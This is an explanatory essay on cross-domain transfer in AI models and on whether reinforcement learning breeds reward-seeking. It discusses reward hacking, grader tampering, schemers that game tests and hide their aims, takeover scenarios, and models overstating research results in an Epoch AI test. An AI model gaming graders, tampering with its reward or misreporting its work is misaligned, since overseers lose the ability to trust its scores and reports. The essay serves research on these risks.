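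Languages are a favourable case because they describe the same world, and the training text includes many translations. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied relations that depend less on what words mean. Their prompts showed triples of arbitrary tokens that followed a rule. For example, after "fox pen fox" and "cup hat cup", a model should complete "sun key" with "sun".

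The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Heads in the early layers turned each token into something like a placeholder, such as "first item" or "second item", based on which tokens matched. Heads in the middle layers predicted the next placeholder, and heads in later layers looked up the token it stood for. The researchers identified these heads by swapping activity between prompts. A rule stored in this form would work with any tokens, which makes it a good candidate for an invariant relationship, although "the third item repeats the first" is one of the simplest abstract relations.

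A model can also learn something in one form and use it in another. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) trained language models on the distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". No training example named the place, but the models could afterwards say that it was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. Smaller models were unreliable at this, and so were larger ones when the hidden structure was complicated. The models already knew where Paris was, so the experiment shows that they connected new data to existing knowledge, not that they learned a new relation and transferred it.

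### Analogies in altered alphabets, pictures and stories

A long-running dispute about transfer concerns letter puzzles. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved puzzles like this about as well as people did. In response, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested people and GPT models on shuffled alphabets, which they printed in the prompt. In an alphabet that begins "x y l k", for example, k comes after l. People still did fairly well, but the GPT models of the time got noticeably worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models relied on the familiar alphabet and had not learned a general idea of "next in order".

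Webb and colleagues answered that shuffled alphabets also test counting. A solver has to keep track of positions to find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar order, and language models did this badly. GPT-4 performed about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting. A model can therefore fail a transfer test because it lacks some other skill that the new version requires. The models tested are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

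*GEB-BENCH* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tries to test recognising a relation separately from using it to connect two things. It uses 25 patterns, such as recursion, symmetry and tiling, each expressed in both pictures and stories. For tiling, a picture might show rows of identical cubbyholes, while the story repeats one sentence template with different people and objects. A model sees a picture and chooses which of four stories has the same pattern. It also names the pattern in each picture and story separately, from a list of four.

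When asked which of four stories shared a picture's pattern, GPT-5.5 chose correctly 71.0% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues also looked at only the questions where a model had correctly named the pattern in the picture and in all four stories, and found that accuracy was still only 76.0% for GPT-5.5 and 71.7% for Gemini. When a simple program did the matching using each model's own labels, accuracy over all the questions rose to 84.3% for GPT-5.5 and 89.5% for Gemini. The models could identify the shared relation when asked about each item, but did not reliably use it when comparing the items directly.

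Some of the errors may come from ambiguous pictures. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that Zhang and colleagues used to review the test, accepted only the intended label for 39% of the pictures and several labels for another 45%. A picture of a camera, for example, could plausibly show self-reference, recursion or nesting. On the 15% of questions where Astra accepted only the intended label for every item, the two models were right 84% and 81% of the time when matching directly, and 97% and 94% when matching through labels. Ambiguity therefore explains part of the problem, but both models still did better through labels when it was removed.

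Larger models did not solve this problem in Qwen3-VL, a family of open models. From the 2-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter one, accuracy at naming the patterns in pictures rose from 31% to 61%. Accuracy at matching pictures to stories rose from 29% to 40% between the two smallest models, but the largest model also scored 40%. GPT-5.5 scored much higher, so this limit does not apply to all models.

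### Does training on mathematics improve other subjects?

Companies train models by reinforcement learning on mathematics partly because a program can check the answers. If this training teaches a general way of reasoning, it should also improve performance on subjects it leaves out. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects.

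Those models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, using either imitation of worked solutions or reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The model trained by reinforcement learning improved on other subjects too, while the one trained by imitation often lost abilities it had before. Imitation also caused larger changes to the model's internal representations and its choice of words. Reinforcement learning may therefore have done better partly because it did less damage to what the model already knew.

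*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that transfer depended on the subject. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of task. The models improved readily at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other subjects, but improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when the training included them. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first three subjects are much more common than the others in the text used for pretraining, the initial stage of next-token prediction.

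This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning on one subject can help a model use knowledge it already has of another. It is weaker evidence that a relation learned from mathematics works in a domain the model knows little about. It also doesn't show what carried over, which might be a relation or just a habit of working in steps and checking the result.

### Transfer or broad training?

A model can succeed on a task it has never seen because it was trained on tasks of the same kind. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (Shi, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A quadratic function of five variables has 21 coefficients, so it generally takes at least 21 examples to determine one. Shi and colleagues trained one transformer on quadratic functions in general. They trained another only on a much smaller family, whose functions are all mixtures of the same two basic functions, without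 telling it what those two were. They then gave both networks a few input–output examples of a new function from the small family and asked for its value at another point.

| Examples in the prompt | Error after training on all quadratics | Error after training on the small family | Error of ordinary regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
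| 20 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The regression, which fits all 21 coefficients from the prompt alone, needed 20 examples to beat the accuracy the second network reached with four. That network had already learned what the functions in the small family had in common, so it could use the prompt mainly to identify which one had produced the examples.

Shi and colleagues also proved a general limit on the error. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the average squared error is at most of the order of

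max{ n^(−1/3), (n²/Γ)^(2/(q+2)) }

where n is the number of examples in the prompt, Γ is the number of training prompts, and q grows with the number of dimensions along which tasks and inputs can vary. A more varied family of tasks requires many more training prompts. Once there are enough of them, the first term dominates, and it doesn't depend on how varied the family is. Most of the work of learning a new task has then already happened during training.

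The network was not trained on the new function, but that function comes from the same distribution as the training functions, and the theorem guarantees nothing about functions from other distributions. Someone who watched the network succeed after four examples could not tell whether it could learn functions in general or only those from the small family it was trained on.

Language models present the same problem on a larger scale. Their training covers so much text, and so many automatically graded exercises, that few subjects are certain to be absent from it. A sceptic can therefore attribute every high score to training data that covered nearly everything tested. Another explanation is that models learn a relation common to thousands of subjects once, because that is easier than learning it thousands of times. The theorem about many tasks and simple solutions would also predict this.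 Under either explanation, models should succeed on most ordinary tests. The explanations lead to different predictions for tasks that share a relation with the training data but not its objects, wording or usual methods.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to contain tasks of this kind. François Chollet, who devised them, began with puzzles that show a solver a few coloured grids before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of these puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to try actions to work out what they do and what counts as winning. Human testers can solve all of the games.

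In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games from ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set using the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and the standard one lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a second harness, which also preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations, the model scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize also reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a compact notation for tracking the state of the game and planning moves.

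This result bears directly on Melanie Mitchell's doubts about language models as simulators. A model that can write down how an unfamiliar game works, and use those rules to choose moves, has built a world model that is more than a map of where things are. But it built that model in its working notes, which researchers can read. The result doesn't establish whether the network's internal activity also contains a model of the game.

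The gap between the two harnesses is a reason not to read too much into low scores. In July, the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, puzzled OpenAI. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when the company turned on two settings that kept the model's reasoning and compressed long conversations. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one game, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. Its training had not changed, so the earlier failures did not show that it had learned nothing applicable to the game.

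Smaller systems have also improved quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25% on private puzzles, up from 24.03% for last year's winner. The ARC-AGI-3 winner scored 72.56%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was not entered in the contest, scored 100% on the games with a special harness.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a highly ranked system that used an open language model without internet access. In each game, its agents tried short sequences of actions to test guesses about the rules. They kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so anything an agent learned about a game had to be in its prompt or files. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard and 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2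 leaderboard.

These systems carry a method of investigation from one game to the next. They act, compare the result with a guess, and write down the guesses that hold up. Frieder designed much of this method into the system. GPT-6 Astra seems to have needed less help, so its result is better evidence that a general model can apply the method in a new setting. Neither result shows that the model recognised a particular relation, such as a fork, from another domain and reused it.

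The puzzles are also more familiar than they look. Their designers restrict them to "core knowledge", basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, so that solving them takes no special education. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde argues that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles already appears in the training puzzles. He trained a small transformer from scratch on the training puzzles and on the worked examples in the evaluation puzzles, but not on the evaluation answers. It scored 44% on the first version of the test and only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A network with no knowledge of language or the wider world can therefore solve many of the older puzzles by recombining familiar concepts. The later versions are harder, but they also test new combinations of basic ideas rather than ideas that are new to a model.

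### New proofs and a missing training method

The most impressive examples of AI systems going beyond their training text come from mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The conjecture says that if no single line is the only connection between two parts of a network, then some collection of closed loops covers every line exactly twice. In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, as the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* The proof settles the problem in the negative by constructing a counterexample.

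These proofs rule out recitation, because nobody had written the solutions down. They also count against the view that networks succeed only on close variations of their training examples. But they do not by themselves show transfer between domains. Mathematics is common in training text and in reinforcement learning, so an unsolved problem can still involve familiar objects and methods. A proof is better evidence of transfer if its main idea comes from a distant field, and finding that out requires examining the argument.

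In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested two models on a less familiar kind of research. It asked them to invent a method for training neural networks that would match one people had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so it is unclear how much of their success came from invention and how much from knowledge picked up in training.

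The same network, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved a famous conjecture but fell far short of a recent result in machine learning, a field that must also be well covered in its training text. Whatever it had learned about finding proofs did not make it equally good at inventing training methods. One plausible reason is that a mathematician or a program can check each step of a proof, whereas an experiment in training a network is slow and expensive and can give misleading results by chance.

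This is a single task with a fixed budget, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much a change of settings can affect a result. The models may also have learned the right relations but lacked the persistence or judgement to test them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to look inside the model, as Arora and colleagues did with time intervals, and check whether it had learned the relation but not used it, or had never learned it.

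## Why might a network that models the world seek reward in new domains?

If a network can carry abstract relations from one domain to another, it might carry over the one that all reinforcement learning tasks share, which is what gets rewarded. Suppose a client asks a network trained on chess, programming and customer letters to draft a contract. If the network had learned to produce whatever graders reward, it might write clauses that look thorough, whether or not they protect the client.

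This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The network models its own situation, including the fact that it is, or may be, in training.
2. This model includes the grader and what the grader scores highly.
3. The rule "do what the grader rewards" earns a high score on every training task.
4. Training strengthens this rule as a motive, so that the network chooses outputs because it expects the grader to reward them.
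5. The motive also acts in domains where the network has had no training.

A world model can make premises 1 and 2 true, but only if it covers more than the subject of the task. Othello-GPT represents the board, but its training data contains nothing about graders. A large language model trains on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning, software tests and the people who rate chatbots, so it can often infer from a prompt how someone will judge its answer.

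Premise 3, which is about the tasks, is true almost by definition because the training algorithm measures success by reward. But the rule helps only a network that can predict what the grader will reward. A network that often guessed wrong would do better to rely on ordinary skill.

A world model does not support premise 4, because the same model can serve any aim. A network could use its knowledge of graders to please them or to deceive them. As for premise 5, a world model could help a network work out what a grader of contracts would like, but the network would also need a motive to act on that knowledge.

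### Scoring well, reward hacking and reward-seeking

A high score does not show why a network earned it. Suppose a network has to write a function that returns the number of days in a month. The grader runs ten tests, one of which wrongly expects 28 days for February 2024, a leap year. A network with ordinary programming skill writes a correct function and passes nine tests. Another network adds a special case that returns 28 for February 2024 and passes all ten. The second network is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

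The special case could come from a habit that earned reward in the past, such as "if a visible test fails, return the answer it expects". It could also come from reward-seeking, if the network represents the grader as a program that runs these ten tests and writes its code to score well on them. To tell the two apart, we could say in the prompt that an experienced programmer will read the code and score it. A reward-seeker that believed this would drop the special case, while a network with the habit might keep it. So reward hacking doesn't prove that a network seeks reward. Reward-seeking also doesn't always lead to hacking, since a reward-seeker with a faultless grader would write good code.

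An agent might also alter the grader, for example by editing the file that contains the tests. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats this as a separate problem and compares it to a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner stimulated the pleasure centre of rats' brains through an electrode.

### Can an agent tell the outcome from the signal?

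In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent could come to pursue the reward signal even if its designers rewarded only good outcomes. Designers use reward to tell the agent that something in the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The agent may conclude that the designers are satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

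*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, describes a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which of these matters by putting a paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that reward follows the box. An agent that maximises reward would then try to control what the camera sees.

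In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that this argument assumes, among other things, that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it has to guess early what earns reward in each game, test its guesses, and use what it learns in the remaining rounds.

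Cohen also assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and can judge when information is worth the reward it must give up to get it. Suppose that the agent earns a reward of 0.6 a day by ordinary work, has 1,000 days left, and thinks there is a 1% chance that reward follows the camera. If it spends one day testing this, it loses at most 0.6. If reward does follow the camera, the agent can show the camera a 1 on each of the remaining 999 days and earn an extra 0.4 each time. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, so the test is worthwhile. With only ten days left, the expected gain would be 0.036, and a rational agent would not run the test.

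This calculation also assumes that the agent can run a test without giving up much reward, and that it does not start out almost certain that reward follows the box. The last assumption is that the agent could gain enough power to protect the signal permanently. Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would then compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, because more energy could always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or human interference.

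Cohen says the argument fails for an agent that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a planet on which a computer simulates a chess game and records the result. The chess agent would treat the simpler hypothesis as certain and never test the more complex one. But an agent that already has to understand computers and cameras for its work needs little extra complexity to represent the hypothesis that its reward depends on what the camera records. A detailed world model therefore makes premise 2 easier to satisfy, and it makes tampering more likely if the agent already maximises reward.

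The interviewers asked whether designers could teach the agent otherwise by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to signal that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward follows the camera except when someone presses the button. He thought enough exceptions might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to investigate this.

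The argument is about an agent that predicts reward and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most, so it assumes Premise 4. A trained neural network, however, performs whatever computations its training strengthened. Cohen's video-game example gives one reason to think these would include predicting and pursuing reward, because a fixed set of habits would do badly in a series of unfamiliar games. But an agent could also succeed in those games by pursuing something that usually accompanies reward, such as winning.

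### Reward as reinforcement

The main objection comes from the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. He was writing about algorithms that use reward to adjust a network's choice of actions directly. In the simplest of these, the change in the network's weights after an action is

Δθ = α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, R is the reward that follows, and α sets the size of the step. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which the weights must move to make the action more likely. The reward only determines how far they move, or reverses the direction if it is negative. The network does not have to represent R at any point.

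In Turner's example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active at the time are mostly about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. Later the robot might learn that the button causes the reward. But it has never been rewarded for pressing the button or thinking about it, so this knowledge gives it no motive to press the button. If the robot understood its situation well enough, it might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of clearing up rubbish.

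Turner disputes the argument that training, by selecting for reward, should produce agents that pursue it. In Turner's view, training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Likewise, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

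Another reply, from a commenter on Turner's essay, is that graders are imperfect. In ordinary work, an agent can then earn reward without doing the task, as in the February example, and training can favour reward over the task even if the agent never finds a button. This is a good answer to the claim that training selects equally for both, but it doesn't show that training favours a general motive to seek reward over a collection of habits such as adding special cases.

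Turner has since revised part of his view. In 2022 he thought that agents would develop other motives before they knew anything about reward. He now says he overlooked that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. A model might therefore reason about reward early in reinforcement learning, and if this reasoning led to high scores, training would strengthen it. He considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. He uses a demanding definition, under which an agent is a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

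His original essay also conceded that varied training might favour reward-seeking. If a network trains on both mazes and sonnets, reasoning about reward could help with both, while only the mazes would strengthen its maze-solving skill. He added that training would select just as strongly for agents that simply did the tasks.

### When skill transfers and the goal does not

Even if training produces a motive, it may not be the one the designers expected. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the networks still avoided the obstacles but generally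 ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. They define it as low reward in a new environment together with behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a device without goals:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Here τ is a record of what the agent does, p_agt(τ) is its probability averaged over agents with many possible goals, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over devices that follow fixed rules. The inequality has to hold on average over the agent's behaviour in the new environment. An observer can then estimate which goal R the agent is pursuing:

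η(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is how plausible the observer found that goal beforehand. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" predict the same behaviour, so watching the agent there cannot separate them.

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. The standard agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and lava better.

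More varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalised much better when just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. But this result doesn't show whether the agents learned to seek the coin or to seek whatever earns reward, because the coin earned the reward in every level. To test for reward-seeking, researchers would need levels in which the agent could tell that the coin no longer earned reward.

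The CoinRun agents also had a critic, which predicted future reward during training, while a separate component, the actor, chose the actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different goals. The critic associated reward with a location, while the actor had learned to move right. An AI system can therefore contain a prediction of reward without using that prediction to choose its actions.

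In another of their games, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It had apparently learned to pursue keys as a goal rather than only as a means to reward.

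*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a case that bears more directly on reward-seeking, because the agent could observe its own reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that always went the wrong way, the agent kept following and lost more and more points, although it would have scored higher by doing nothing.

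This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking, even when the agent can see its reward. But the agent's training had not required it to pay attention to reward, because following the partner had always worked. If the partner had often been wrong, the agent would have scored badly by following it, and checking the reward would have helped. More varied training did help in another of Shah and colleagues' games, where agents collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting too many shields after the monsters had gone. Those trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on the full 200 steps.

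*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes changing what training optimises. An agent trained to maximise its average score can pursue the wrong goal in rare situations with little effect on that average. Training can instead minimise the agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score across all situations. The paper proves that this objective prevents goal misgeneralisation, although existing training methods do not always achieve it.

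Premise 5 requires a motive to keep working in unfamiliar surroundings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that simple goals can do this. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and in most cases then trained them to reach a second object. They tested 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that the agents had never seen. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and modelled the choice between A and B as

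P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score(A) − score(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, even though nothing in the training had required the choices to be this consistent.

Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second. When the two target objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agent came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the new object's other feature. If language models behave similarly, a motive that helps early in reinforcement learning could prevent others from forming later. This might favour reward-seeking or work against it, depending on which motives the model starts with.

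### Why several motives fit the same training

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed a general way to compare possible motives, which Mallen described in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). The model treats an AI system as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the system's actions. A pattern has more influence if it changes the probabilities of actions by a larger amount or in more situations. Training selects patterns whose actions lead to reward, so a pattern is "fit" if it causes behaviour that increases its own later influence.

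A motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. To estimate a motive's fitness, one asks what it would make the system do in training and traces the effects on reward, and then on the motive's influence after deployment, when the system is in use. In the February example, a motive to write correct code is less than perfectly fit, because it fails the faulty test. At least three other kinds of motive would pass:

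- A reward-seeker adds the special case because it expects the grader to reward it.
- A schemer has a long-term aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible. It adds the special case because a high score will help it stay in use and pursue that aim later.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives. One of them might be to satisfy any visible test, and another might be to write comments that graders like.

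All three earn the same reward, so which one training produces depends on implicit priors, the model's term for anything else that makes a motive more or less likely. Reward-seeking and scheming may have an advantage because a single goal covers every task. There are many possible long-term aims, which favours scheming. But a schemer has to reason from its aim to the need for a high score, and training might remove this step if it never affects behaviour. Narrow habits are faster than both reward-seeking and scheming.

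Mallen's main argument against kludges is that new training environments would strengthen a general motive to score well. A network might have no suitable habit for a new environment but still be able to predict what would earn a high score there. A general motive to score well would then succeed, so training would strengthen it. This would happen again in each new environment, much as varied text leads language models to learn general patterns instead of memorising passages.

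This argument gives premise 4 some support. A world model also matters most here, because the network has to predict what will score well before it has practised. But the argument works only if new environments keep requiring new habits. If developers use only a few kinds of grader, one habit for each might be enough. Researchers have since proposed equations for how many environments it would take to favour the general motive.

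The model also doesn't predict that the fittest motive will prevail. Mallen notes that many current systems probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have earned them more reward. Early training can also limit what a system tries later. If graders catch and penalise a system for a crude hack, it may never discover a subtler version that would succeed. Brown and Young's agents kept their early preferences through later training, which suggests that earlier training can have this kind of lasting effect.

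### From reward-seekers to fitness-seekers

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that reward is only one of several simple goals that would lead to high scores in training. He calls AIs with such goals fitness-seekers. They aim to influence what the AI system does after deployment, or to achieve a close cause of that influence, such as reward.

One kind of fitness-seeker pursues reward for the whole episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward. Another cares only about the return on its current action:

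Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. If γ is 1, every action then has a return equal to that reward, and the two motives lead to the same behaviour. They could differ if the agent had a chance to seize control of the reward system. Mallen thinks that an agent concerned only with its current action might be less likely to do so, because a takeover would probably need many actions to work together.

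A third kind, the influence-seeker, wants to remain in use and will give up reward if necessary. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with what Mallen calls an honest test, in which they truthfully offer the system a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. The table shows what a system with only one of these motives would do, assuming it believes the offer and the February grader checks only the ten tests.

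| Motive | Faulty February test | Honest test | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the developers' instructions | Writes correct code | Refuses | Follows instructions |
| Kludge of narrow motives | Adds the special case | Depends on its habits | Depends on its habits |
| Reward-seeker | Adds the special case | Accepts | May act as if still in training |
| Influence-seeker | Adds the special case | Refuses, to stay in use | Tries to stay in use |
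| Schemer | Adds the special case | Probably refuses, to avoid discovery | Seeks long-term power |

A reward-seeker might learn not to believe the offers, so refusing one does not prove that a system has the intended motive. Mallen also warns that developers who train away every motive they can detect may end up with a system whose motive is harder to detect.

The entry for a reward-seeker after deployment is uncertain because premise 5 leaves unclear what seeking reward would involve when nobody is scoring a contract. Developers might keep training the system while people use it, so there would still be a grader. Otherwise, the system might always act as if it were in training, however unlikely that seemed, which Mallen calls conditioning on being in training. Such a reward-seeker would draft the contract for an imagined grader. One that did not condition on being in training would give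 more weight to its other motives as it became more confident that nobody was grading it.

A network that seeks reward only when it believes it is in training might wrongly conclude that training is over, make less effort and lose reward. But this disadvantage is small if training tasks never look much like real use. Two networks could therefore both seek reward in every training task and still behave differently in real use, such as when a client asks for a contract.

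### What happens when a system reflects on its motives

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, praised the behavioral selection model but objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be one of the main influences on the motives of powerful AI systems. A system that can examine its own goals might change them for reasons unrelated to its past rewards. Mallen has since agreed that the omission is important and that reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations. He compares reflection to the influence of culture on people, whose motives evolution only partly explains.

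Reflection could work against reward-seeking. Turner's robot would avoid the reward button to protect its existing aim of clearing up rubbish. Mallen expects that even a reward-seeking system might not stay that way. If it also had a weak long-term aim, that aim might win out, because a system has a reason to preserve its goals if it cares about the future, but not if it cares only about its current reward. The concept of reward may also be hard to apply in unfamiliar situations. If a system gained complete control of its own grader, it could give any action the highest score, so "do what the grader rewards" would no longer favour one action over another.

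## When does training on many tasks favour reward-seeking over task-specific skill?

Mallen argued that each new training environment strengthens a general motive to score well. The argument doesn't settle how many environments this would take, or whether a network would learn each task by ordinary means first. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 LessWrong post, expresses the argument in equations. It defines a reward-seeker as a network that habitually reasons about wanting reward, in many environments, and acts on that reasoning. It hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes this habit more likely to emerge.

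### Two routes to the same reward

Suppose we could sort every attempt at a task into two kinds, according to whether the network reasoned about the grader. The expected reward is then

J = p·a + (1 − p)·b

where p is the chance that the network reasons about the grader, a is its success rate when it does, and b is its success rate when it does not. The post calls a the reward-seeking skill and b the local skill. The difference a − b is the skill gap. In the February example, a network that works out what the faulty test expects passes all ten tests and a network that only programs well does not, so the gap is positive.

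All three quantities must stay between 0 and 1. The model therefore makes each of them a sigmoid of an unbounded number, called a latent:

p = σ(z), a = σ(x), b = σ(y), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u)

The slope of a sigmoid is σ(1 − σ). If training moves each latent in proportion to its effect on J, the updates are

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b)

dx/dt = α · p · a(1 − a)

dy/dt = β · (1 − p) · b(1 − b)

The first equation resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a variant spreads through a population. The habit of reasoning about the grader spreads if it improves the score, but only slowly while it is rare. The other two equations describe how skills improve with practice. A skill improves only on attempts that use it, so x changes at a rate proportional to p, and y at a rate proportional to 1 − p. The learnabilities, α and β, set how fast each skill improves with a given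 amount of practice.

### From one task to a hundred

Suppose a network reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and succeeds in 80% of those attempts and 50% of the others. If both learnabilities are 1, the latent for this habit grows at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.00297. The latent for local skill grows at 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, about 83 times as fast, so local skill improves first.

These are only the initial rates. When the equations are solved numerically, the habit of reasoning about the grader rises from 1% of attempts to 1.01% by the time local skill catches up with reward-seeking skill. After that, reasoning about the grader lowers the score, so the habit fades.

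Now suppose the network trains on 100 such tasks at once. The result depends on transfer, which is how much an update on one task changes the same quantity on the others. If the habit transfers fully across all 100 tasks, their updates add up and it grows at a rate of 0.297. If local skill does not transfer at all, it still grows at 0.2475 on each task. The habit now starts out growing faster than local skill, but that doesn't guarantee that it will end up stronger.

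| Tasks and transfer | Habit, initial rate | Reward-seeking skill, initial rate | Local skill, initial rate | Share of attempts that reason about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 0.00297 | 0.0016 | 0.2475 | Peaks at about 1.01%, then falls |
| 100 tasks, only the habit transfers | 0.297 | 0.0016 | 0.2475 | Peaks at about 6%, then falls |
| 100 tasks, the habit and reward-seeking skill transfer | 0.297 | 0.16 | 0.2475 | Rises past 99% |
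| 100 tasks, everything transfers | 0.297 | 0.16 | 24.75 | Peaks at about 1.01%, then falls |

When only the habit of seeking reward transfers, local skill on each task still catches up eventually. When reward-seeking skill transfers as well, it stays ahead and the habit takes over. Local skill then stalls at about 74%, because the network has almost stopped practising it. When local skill transfers too, all three rates are 100 times those for a single task, so training follows the same course 100 times faster. Training on more tasks therefore favours reward-seeking only if it transfers better than the skills that compete with it.

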